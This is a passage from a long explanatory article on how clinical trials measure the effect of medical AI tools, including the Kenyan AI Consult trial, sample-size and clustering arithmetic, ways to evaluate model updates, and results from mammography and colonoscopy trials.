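Only the last difference was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes, so they no longer counted as merely at risk. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers made nine comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one falsely significant result 37% of the time. Several other rows have too few patients to support firm conclusions. For example, with about 30 malaria prescriptions in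 each group, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.17 to 3.43.

Patients were equally satisfied in the two groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while using GPT-4o cost 4 cents. The researchers decided after the trial to compare spending, and the 4 cents doesn't include building the software or training staff.

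### No sign of harm is not proof of safety

The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the group with the tool (0.3%) and 17 in the group without it (0.4%) died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, the same as for treatment failure, but with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The data are about equally consistent with the tool preventing most deaths and admissions and with it nearly doubling them.

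The paper describes the tool as safe in its summary, but warns in its discussion that the trial could not detect rare, severe harms. The reviewers examined each case, so their judgement adds some reassurance. But they would have struggled to recognise that a patient had died because a clinician saw a green mark and stopped looking for the cause of a symptom.

### The arithmetic of sample size

Researchers choose the size of a trial by deciding what difference they want to detect and how sure they want to be of detecting it. For a yes-or-no outcome, Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for the number of patients in each group. Leaving out clustering for the moment, it is:

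n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of patients who have the event without the tool, and p₂ is the share who have it with the tool. 1.96 corresponds to the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. 0.84 corresponds to a statistical power of 80%, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

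Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The term in square brackets is then 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 patients per group.

The formula assumes that every patient provides separate information, but the hundredth patient of a careful or careless clinician adds less than the first. The design effect corrects for this:

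design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between clinicians. The design effect is 1 if ρ is 0, when clinicians don't differ, and m if ρ is 1, when all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. In the second case, 90 patients of the same clinician give the researchers no more information than one patient would.

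Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056. Differences between clinicians would then account for only about half a percent of the variation, but the trial would still need 50% more patients. The researchers also allowed for losing 10% of patients. The table applies the same allowances to two smaller effects.

| Effect to detect, with 80% power | Per group, before clustering | Both groups, before clustering | Both groups, after clustering and 10% losses |
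|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls by half, from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 4,600 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls by 23%, from 2% to 1.54% | 12,900 | 25,800 | 43,000 |
| Death or admission falls by 25%, from 0.37% to 0.27% | 60,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |

The planned 9,000 patients were therefore more than enough to detect a halving of treatment failure. Detecting a 23% fall takes more than five times as many patients as detecting a halving, mainly because the number needed depends on the square of the difference. With the number of patients Agweyu and colleagues analysed and the design effect they assumed, the trial had a little under 30% power to detect a 23% fall. If AI Consult prevents 23% of failures, a trial like this one would miss the effect about seven times out of ten.

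Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial assuming that treatment would fail in 2% of patients without the tool, and that is the rate they found. They nevertheless say that failures were rarer than they had expected and that this made the result less precise. The real weakness of the plan was the assumption that software advice could halve treatment failure. The trial tested that assumption, and the interval for the tool's effect just excludes a halving.

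During the trial, its sponsor, the non-profit PATH, asked two outside academics how much larger the trial would have to be to detect a difference in serious events such as death and hospital admission. They estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. Both estimates are broadly in line with the last row of the table, given how much the number depends on the effect size and the clustering. NPR quotes Mateen's figure next to a remark that treatment failures are rare, but by the same arithmetic, detecting a 23% fall in treatment failures would take about 43,000 patients.

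### Why a longer trial would not have been enough

The table assumes that each clinician still sees about 90 patients, so a trial with 43,000 patients would need nearly 480 clinicians. Penda has just over 100, so running the trial for a year instead of three months would not meet this requirement.

Each additional patient per clinician adds less information than the one before. With ρ at 0.0056, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 60 unrelated patients, and 900 provide as much as about 150. The equivalent number never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, or about 178, however many patients the clinician sees. Fifty-two clinicians can therefore provide the equivalent of at most about 9,300 unrelated patients per group, but detecting a 23% fall requires 12,900.

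*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for this problem. Each group must have more clinicians than ρ times the number of patients it would need without clustering. Here that is 12,900 × 0.0056, or about 72, but the trial had 51 clinicians in one group and 52 in the other. Even with unlimited time, its power to detect a 23% fall would not have exceeded about 66%.

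These figures depend on the ρ that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial. If clinicians differ less than assumed, a longer trial at Penda might work. But the simple formula overestimates a trial's efficiency because clinicians see unequal numbers of patients. In practice, it is better to recruit more clinicians, usually by including other clinic networks, before extending how long each one takes part.

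### The earlier study: fewer mistakes

Penda had already tested almost the same tool between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, using 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. About half of the 106 clinicians had the tool. The researchers then gave the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians, who did not know that the study was about an AI tool, scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the seven weeks after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

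| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits lowers the error rate by about 7 percentage points. If that is a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. A few thousand notes were enough because errors were so common. Before allowing for clustering, the sample-size formula gives about 700 visits per group to detect a 13% fall from 57%, and about 42,600 to detect the same percentage fall from 2%, the rate of treatment failure.

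One weakness of this finding is that two physicians rating the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. They scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement tends to shrink the measured difference between groups and is unlikely to create one. A bigger worry is that the physicians could see only what clinicians had written. Two LLMs that also rated the notes found 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% for the physicians. Korom and colleagues suggest that this might be because clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes that an LLM had already checked.

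OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### The earlier study: what patients reported

Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit. Among those they reached, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The p-value was 0.23, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Almost equal shares of each group went to a pharmacist (3.4% and 3.5%), went to another clinic on their own initiative (3.0% and 2.9%) or made an unplanned return to Penda (6.0% and 6.2%).

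Staff reached only about 38% of patients, so the study provides little evidence about how patients fared overall. The trial reached nearly everyone, so it is much better evidence on this point, even though it is a quarter of the size.

In the calls, 7.9% of patients whom the raters thought had received an inappropriate medicine had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. This complicates both studies. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If so, some patients may come back because a clinician followed the tool's advice and withheld an unnecessary antibiotic. A return visit with unresolved symptoms could count as treatment failure in the trial, so the trial may have counted some good decisions as failures.

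Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients whose clinician had the tool and five about patients whose clinician did not. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of these patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool raised red alerts, but nobody saw them because the clinician was in the control group. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. It recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The right advice might have helped in both cases, but two cases are too few to estimate how often that happens.

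### From fewer mistakes to fewer sick patients

Together, the studies suggest that AI Consult leads clinicians to write better notes and probably to make fewer mistakes. Blinded raters reached similar conclusions in both studies. The trial makes it unlikely that AI Consult halves treatment failure, but a smaller benefit is still possible.

The earlier study also gives reason to expect a small benefit. Suppose that half of all treatment failures result from a clinician's mistake, and that the tool prevents 13% of those mistakes. It would then prevent 6.5% of failures, or slightly more than one per 1,000 patients. Detecting that difference would take about 590,000 patients, with the trial's allowances for clustering and losses, while Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. The true share of failures due to mistakes could well be lower than half. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors,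 points out in the University of Birmingham's statement that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without much treatment.

A benefit that small could still be worth paying for. The model's fees are 4 cents per patient, so each failure prevented would cost $40 if the tool prevented one per 1,000 patients, and $8 if it prevented five. A clinic that trusts the evidence on mistakes could reasonably install the tool if it keeps monitoring for harm and does not tell patients that the tool has been shown to improve their health.

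The benefit could also be larger elsewhere. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, and an earlier set of automatic reminders had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics without such systems may have more mistakes for the tool to prevent.

A future trial could also enrol patients who are more likely to get worse. If treatment failed for 10% of them instead of 2%, researchers could detect a 23% fall with about 8,000 patients, fewer than Agweyu and colleagues enrolled. The result would apply only to patients at that level of risk, but a missed diagnosis is most likely to matter for them.

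## Testing software that changes faster than trials

A trial large enough to settle whether AI Consult prevents treatment failure would probably still be running when Penda switched the tool to a different model. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, but the version it tested was already outdated when the results came out.

### Twelve weeks of enrolment, eleven months to publication

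| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Penda introduces AI Consult, and clinicians press a button to get advice |
| January 2025 | A redesigned version starts checking visits automatically |
| 22 April 2025 | The trial begins enrolling patients |
| May 2025 | Date of the GPT-4o release that the trial report names |
| 16 July 2025 | The trial stops enrolling patients |
| 26 June 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |

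OpenAI already had stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, when Korom and colleagues published their earlier study in July 2025. A year later the gap was wider. Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their result a "temporal benchmark", a measure of what the tool could do at one date. Enrolment began before May 2025, so the model may also have changed during the first weeks of the trial.

Most of the delay came after the last patient had finished two weeks of follow-up. Enrolling patients twice as fast would have saved six weeks, while releasing the results as soon as they were ready might have saved months.

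### What one version's result says about the next

Newer language models are usually stronger, so AI Consult would probably give better advice with a newer one. Penda can easily replace GPT-4o, because the tool sends a general-purpose model a prompt (written instructions) along with the clinician's notes. If the old version caused no detectable harm and the new one makes fewer mistakes, it seems reasonable to expect the new one to be at least as safe.

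But the effect on patients also depends on when advice appears, how it looks and whether clinicians habitually read it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. In July, the share ranged from 29.3% at one clinic to 53.7% at another. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how clinicians had to press a button and then choose one of four prompts, one of which Penda added only in September. The redesigned tool needs no button, so it can reach about twice as many visits even if its advice is no better.

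The redesigned tool's effect also changed while the model stayed the same. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check was still red. A red last check suggests that nobody had fixed the problem. At first the share was 35% to 40% for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't. Penda then cut the tool's response time to under three seconds on average, adjusted its alerts, coached clinicians, and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

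An update could undo such gains. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice is awkward to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. A stronger model that took 30 seconds might help less. A new model might also apply the old prompt more strictly and raise too many alerts, which clinicians would then start to ignore. In early tests, the tool raised so many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history that Penda had to relax the rule.

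Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, use a simulation to show that a more accurate model can even be worse for patients. They simulated four equally large groups of patients with different chances of falling ill. Doctors were already watching the group at highest risk, so an alert raised survival there by only 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 50 to 60 in the other groups. From the values they chose, one can work out how two models would do:

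| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that trigger an alert | The two at highest risk | All except the one at highest risk |
| Correct predictions | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Patients who survive | 48% | 71% |

Model A is more accurate, but half of its alerts are about patients doctors were already watching. The example shows that this can happen, but its numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

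An old result is therefore good evidence about a new version if clinicians will see much the same alerts at the same moments, but weaker evidence if the alerts change, even when the new model is more accurate on every test.

### Freezing, limiting or following the changes

Researchers can handle updates in three main ways:

| Approach | What may change during the trial | What the result describes | Main drawback |
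|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Nothing in the software | One version | It may be out of date on publication |
| Allow limited updates | Only what the plan permits, such as an alert threshold | A group of similar versions | Someone must judge in advance which changes are minor |
| Test the evolving system | Model, prompts, screens and staff training | One organisation's way of running and improving the tool | Others may not be able to copy it |

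Freezing the software during a trial gives the clearest result, but clinicians keep learning, so not everything stays constant. Freezing also becomes hard to defend if researchers find a fault that could hurt patients and leave it unfixed to avoid changing the software mid-trial.

Allowing updates complicates the analysis. If a hospital replaces version 1.0 with version 1.1 in June, comparing patients before and after June has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests using the parametric g-formula, a statistical method that estimates what would have happened if version 1.0 had stayed in use. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the underlying statistical model fits reality.

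A cleaner solution is a platform trial, which can add and drop treatments under a single plan. When version 1.1 is ready, the trial randomly assigns each new patient to care with version 1.0, version 1.1 or neither. The difficulty is the number of patients needed, because two versions of a tool usually differ less from each other than either differs from no tool. Suppose treatment fails in 1.54% of patients with the old version of AI Consult and in 1.4% with a new one. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting that difference would take about 116,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. A platform trial is more practical for common events, since distinguishing a 50% rate of treatment errors from a 46% rate takes about 2,400 visits per group.

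### Dynamic deployment

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes "dynamic deployment", in which a tool keeps changing while patients and clinicians use it. The paper contrasts this with the usual "linear" approach, in which developers train a model, freeze it, install it and then monitor it.

They propose testing the whole system, including the model, its users, the screens users see, and the procedure for making changes. The hospital continuously collects feedback, such as readmissions within 30 days, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews of the model's output, and results from small experiments. It responds by retraining the model, switching to another one, rewriting the prompt, or teaching staff to use the tool better. A trial can still randomly assign some patients or clinicians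 to the evolving system and others to ordinary care.

A trial of the whole system, including its updates, represents tools like AI Consult more realistically than a trial of a frozen version. In the first month of its 2025 rollout, Penda did much of what Rosenthal and colleagues recommend. A trial of the whole system would also show whether patients benefit when a hospital installs such a tool and keeps improving it, which matters to hospital managers.

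The result would be harder for anyone else to use. If the tool harmed patients in its first three months and helped them in the next nine, the average for the year would describe neither period. A second hospital could buy the final version, but its staff would lack the habits that the first hospital's staff developed while using earlier versions. Researchers can reduce the averaging problem by recording every change and planning to report results by period, although each period then has fewer patients.

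Rosenthal and colleagues argue that medicine already has a precedent for dynamic deployment, because some early drug trials have for decades used incoming results to decide how to assign the next patients. The comparison is only partly convincing, because dynamic deployment changes the treatment itself, whereas a 10 mg dose in those trials stays the same from the first day to the last.

They also acknowledge that hospitals would have to pay for the systems that collect feedback, and that many leading language models belong to companies that don't let customers retrain them. They expect less benefit for predictable tasks such as reading images, and think the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or software that acts without human supervision.

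### When a warning sign should lead to a new trial

Nobody can run an outcome trial for every update, so hospitals need a way to decide which changes deserve one. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, offers a framework for this. It separates three activities:

- **Performance monitoring** checks the software, including how many alerts it raises and whether its risk estimates are calibrated (about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event).
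- **Clinical impact monitoring** follows outcomes such as deaths among patients exposed to the tool, but has no comparison group.
- **Evidence generation** uses trials or other causal methods to estimate what the tool contributes.

A hospital needs all three because a model's accuracy and its benefit to patients can change separately. Staff may gradually stop responding to a model that is still accurate, or a model's accuracy may fall without harming anyone because clinicians have learned which alerts to ignore.

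Before launch, the hospital sets limits for each measure and decides which updates it will allow. A team that includes a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient representative reviews the figures and chooses a response:

| What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Calibration slips within the agreed limits and outcomes seem unaffected | Keep monitoring |
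| Performance falls in a way that could affect patients, for example in one age group | Pause the tool or restore the old version for those patients, correct the model, and run a trial that measures both its performance and a patient outcome |
| A major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease or its standard treatment | Pause the tool and run a full outcome trial before restarting it |

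In the framework's main example, a sepsis model's calibration worsens three months after launch for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for those patients and finds that a change in staff routines has altered when data reach the model. Engineers recalibrate the model, run the new version silently for seven days, and switch the alerts back on.

The framework's main strength is that the team agrees on the limits before anyone has a reason to defend the tool. But without a randomised control group, the limits could lead a hospital to pause a model whose alerts work, because the cases they prevent are counted as false alarms. The sepsis example also ends without a trial, so the hospital doesn't learn whether the new version helps older patients. That may be acceptable for a minor recalibration, but many minor changes could together produce a model that no trial has tested.

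### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

When a new trial is necessary, it may be able to reuse data from an earlier one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE, which takes participants from a trial of an old model and counts them again in the trial of a new one.

Their main example is software that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. In the old trial, the researchers enrolled women whom the old model flagged as high-risk, and chance decided which of them had an extra scan by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The trial of the new model would then proceed as follows:

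1. The researchers run the new model on the stored mammograms from the old trial.
2. They keep the women whom the new model also flags. The old trial has already recorded what happened to these women, with and without the extra scan.
3. They run both models on new mammograms and enrol women whom only the new model flags. Chance decides who has the extra scan.
4. They calculate the scan's effect separately in the reused and the new participants, and combine the two results.

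Agreement between the models matters because a woman flagged by both could have entered either trial and had the same chance of the same scan, so her result should not depend on which model flagged her. The researchers must recruit women whom only the new model flags, because the old trial did not include them. They exclude data from women whom only the old model flagged.

The combined estimate is:

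effect = c × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

Here c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags.

### An example with 80% agreement

Suppose the outcome is an advanced cancer, and an ordinary trial of the new model would need 10,000 patients. The old trial also had 10,000, split equally between scan and no scan, and each model flags 80% of the patients the other flags. The researchers can reuse 8,000 patients from the old trial and need to enrol only 2,000.

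| | Cancers without the scan | Cancers with the scan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models (reused) | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 1.0 point |
| Flagged by the new model only (enrolled) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 0.5 points |

The combined effect is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points, or nine fewer advanced cancers per 1,000 patients. The 95% interval is about 3 to 15 fewer, so the result is statistically significant.

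Nearly all of this evidence comes from patients the old model had already flagged. Among the newly flagged patients, the interval runs from 16 fewer cancers per 1,000 to 6 more, so the scan may not help them. A hospital could read the trial as proof that the new model is worth having, although it provides little evidence about the patients for whom the new model makes a difference. The researchers should report the two groups separately, and enrol more newly flagged patients if the choice between the models depends on their results. Reusing patients from the old trial also carries any chance error in its results into the new one.

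The 80% overlap has to hold for the people flagged by each model. If the old model flagged twice as many people as the new one, only 40% of the old trial's participants would qualify, so the researchers could reuse 4,000 patients and would have to enrol 6,000 new ones.

### How much reuse could save

Nercessian and colleagues compared six pairs of real models, each with an old model and a new one, by looking at the 5% of cases that each model rated as highest-risk. The old model had flagged between 2.5% and 64.8% of the new model's high-risk cases, so no pair reached 80% agreement. Agreement was lowest when the old model was trained to estimate breast density and the new one to predict cancer.

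Overlap between the cases two models flag as high-risk is a stricter measure than their overall agreement. Two breast cancer models, ImgOnly DL and its successor Mirai, shared 46.6% of their high-risk cases, but they gave the same answer for about 95% of all mammograms because both leave most women unflagged.

The researchers then simulated a trial of Mirai that reused a completed trial of ImgOnly DL. They assumed that 2% of high-risk women would develop this cancer and that extra MRI would cut that rate by 30%.

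| | Ordinary trial | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Participants needed | 20,392 | 20,392 |
| Reused from the old trial | 0 | 9,503 |
| Newly enrolled | 20,392 | 10,889 |
| New MRI scans | 4,079 | 2,178 |

At $1,500 per scan, avoiding the 1,901 scans would save about $2.85 million, or about $1.43 million if the old trial were only half complete.

The design may save more money than time. Mirai flags 5% of mammograms, so an ordinary trial would need about 408,000 mammograms to find 20,392 high-risk women, even if all of those women agreed to take part. Women whom only Mirai flags are about half as common, so finding 10,889 of them also takes about 408,000 mammograms. The new participants would still need three years of follow-up. Reuse would speed up the trial if a shortage of money or scanners was delaying it, but not if the researchers were waiting for suitable patients.

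### What reuse takes for granted

Reuse is valid only if a patient flagged by both models would have had the same prospects in either trial. According to a checklist by Nercessian and colleagues, the two trials must enrol similar patients, define and measure outcomes in the same way, and offer the same intervention, and clinicians must follow the models' recommendations equally closely.

These conditions can stop holding over time even if the software hardly changes. If more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, fewer will develop cancer than in the old trial, so there will be fewer cancers for the scan to detect. New scanners can also make old results unrepresentative. If the old trial included few women from ethnic minorities, reusing its data without correction will leave them underrepresented again.

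Clinicians may also respond differently to the same output from different models. Chen and Oberst point out that doctors who have had many false alarms from a model may ignore its next alert, even when it is right. This matters much more when doctors use the software's output to decide what to do than in the MRI trial, where the model only selects patients and scans are assigned at random.

For such tools, Chen and Oberst use the old trial to calculate a range for the new model's effect, without enrolling anyone new. In an invented example, doctors trust the old and new models equally, and the two give the same output for 80% of patients. Of those patients, 90% recovered in the old trial. The old trial never tested the new model's output for the other 20%, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. The recovery rate with the new model is therefore between 72% and 92%, a range too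 wide to be much use.

Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the range by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Suppose the old model was wrong about all the patients in the 20%, of whom 70% recovered anyway, and the new model is right about them. At least 70% of them should then recover with the new model, and the range shrinks to 86–92%. The method requires knowing the correct diagnosis for everyone in the old trial. The assumption could also fail, for example if a correct diagnosis leads to a harmful treatment.

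Both methods have been tried only in simulations. Chen and Oberst also recommend including several models in the original trial. This makes a later model more likely to agree with at least one of them for any given patient, and it lets researchers check whether patients fare equally well when different models give the same output.

### Why risk scores are easier than free text

A risk score with a threshold gives one of two answers, so a computer can compare two models' answers for thousands of past patients in minutes. Agreement is harder to check when models give advice in ordinary language. Two models might both raise a red alert about an antibiotic, with one recommending that the clinician stop it and the other suggesting a different drug. Someone would have to decide whether the two recommendations would have led to the same treatment. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*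 adds that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and warns that its framework is not sufficient for such models.

AI Consult also gives advice at several points in a visit, from the first vital signs to the treatment plan. If two models had an independent 90% chance of giving equivalent advice at each of five points, they would agree at all five in only 59% of visits (0.9⁵).

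The first model's advice has also changed the old records. If GPT-4o prompted a clinician to measure a child's oxygen level, the final notes contain the measurement. Researchers who gave those notes to a new model could not tell whether it would have given the same prompt, because the measurement would no longer be missing. They would need a copy of the notes from each moment when the old model gave advice. Even then, they could fairly compare only the first piece of advice in each visit, since different advice at that point might have changed the rest of the visit.

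## What trials that followed patients have found

Researchers have run more than a hundred randomised trials of medical AI, and most report a benefit. Usually the benefit was that doctors found more growths, worked faster or ordered different tests. Only a few trials counted deaths, strokes or cancers that screening had missed, and their results range from no detectable difference to a third fewer deaths.

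### Why most trials count as successes

In the review by Han and colleagues, which covers trials up to 2023, 70 of the 86 trials (81%) had a favourable result on their main measure. In 46 of the 86, that measure was how well doctors or software detected disease. Half of the trials had fewer than 360 patients, and 54 took place at a single centre. Four groups, three of them companies that make colonoscopy equipment or software, ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology.

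Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in a newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, which covered 54 trials from 2017 to 2025. They classed 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. They based this on each trial's main measure, the size of the effect and the original researchers' own interpretation, so a trial could be positive without improving anyone's health. Two of the positive trials found changes that may be worthwhile but are not improvements in health. In one, older people with chronic pain engaged more often with a voice assistant when it personalised their morning routine (74% against 58%). In the other, cancer doctors recorded conversations about serious illness with 13.5% of patients instead of 3.4%.

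The review also labels results inconsistently. Software-supported therapy for back pain did as well as therapy by telephone and took about half as much of the therapists' time, which the review labels positive. An AI lifestyle programme for people at risk of diabetes also did as well as human coaches, but the review labels this result neutral. In that trial, 31.7% of people using the programme reached the target, compared with 31.9% of those with human coaches.

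Ceccarelli and colleagues see the agreement between their result and Han's as a reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because several trials appear in both reviews and only 15 of the 54 in Ceccarelli's came out after Han's search ended.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more often than disappointing ones, probably raises both percentages. Han and colleagues cite a count of 627 AI trials on a public register, of which only nine were easy to find in print. Many of the others were still running, which explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how many of the unpublished trials failed. Suppose researchers finish 100 trials and 50 have favourable results. If they publish 90% of the favourable results and 30% of the rest, journals will contain 45 successes and 15 failures, a success rate of 75%. These publication rates are invented, but they show how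 tools that fail in half of their trials could produce a literature much like the one in these reviews.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, measured an outcome much closer to patients' health. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk and sent those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

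The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds or within two years of their last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
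| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or further advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than the least aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the first row, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. But the difference is only about 11 cancers, roughly 82 against 93, with some 53,000 women in each group. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The next three rows also favour AI, but by a rough calculation chance could explain each of them. Confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take about 590,000 women per group, by the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial.

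The researchers set out to test only whether AI screening leads to at least 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. If the true ratio were 1.18, AI screening would miss about 300 more of these cancers per million women screened. A health service has to decide whether the benefits justify that risk.

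The clearest benefit is that the software saves radiologists' time. If it sends 90 of every 100 mammograms to a single radiologist, those 100 need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was about 44% in earlier results from the trial, which is a large gain for a screening programme short of radiologists. The saving doesn't carry over to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

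The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is easy to overrate because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if no interval cancers are prevented. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, found at screening or in the following interval, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, the 76 extra cancers found would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of these would have caused symptoms years later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often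 harmless.

Gommers and colleagues do not report deaths from breast cancer. Such deaths can come many years after diagnosis, and few women in a trial like this will die of the disease, so even MASAI may be too small to detect a difference. For now, Sweden has a good reason to use AI in screening because it saves a great deal of work with no sign of harm, though nobody has shown that it saves lives.

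### More growths found in the bowel, and perhaps some skill lost

Colonoscopy has far more trials than mammography, but the trials in these reviews count growths, not the cancers that appear later. In most of them, doctors found more growths with AI. Ceccarelli and colleagues list an Italian trial in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In two Chinese trials, the figures were 16% against 8%, and 28.9% against 16.5%. A British trial found a smaller difference, 71.4% against 65.0%, which could be due to chance. The rates without AI vary so much because the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. For example, many of the British patients had already had a positive stool test.

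Two colonoscopies in a row measure more directly what doctors miss. In a trial of 230 patients in Italy, Britain and the United States, each patient had one examination with the software and one without, in random order. Any growth that doctors found only in the second examination counted as missed in the first. Doctors missed 15.5% of adenomas when the first examination used the software and 32.4% when it did not.

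The software helps doctors find more growths, but it is less clear whether patients benefit, because few if any of the extra growths are advanced adenomas, as an earlier section described. In an American trial of 1,033 patients, doctors found 0.99 adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.85 without it, or about one extra for every seven examinations. Doctors must then remove each extra growth and decide how soon to examine the patient again. A trial that counted bowel cancers in the years after a colonoscopy, as MASAI counted breast cancers, could show whether this extra work is worthwhile.

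The software may also make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI for some examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software in the three months after. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the fall is large, and nobody has ruled out the obvious explanation that doctors search less carefully once they are used to being prompted.

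If the effect is real, it also complicates the many randomised trials in which the same doctors examine both groups of patients. A doctor who has come to depend on the software will do worse than before in the control group, so the software will seem to add more than it does. Contamination makes it seem to add less.

### Heart disease, intensive care and primary care

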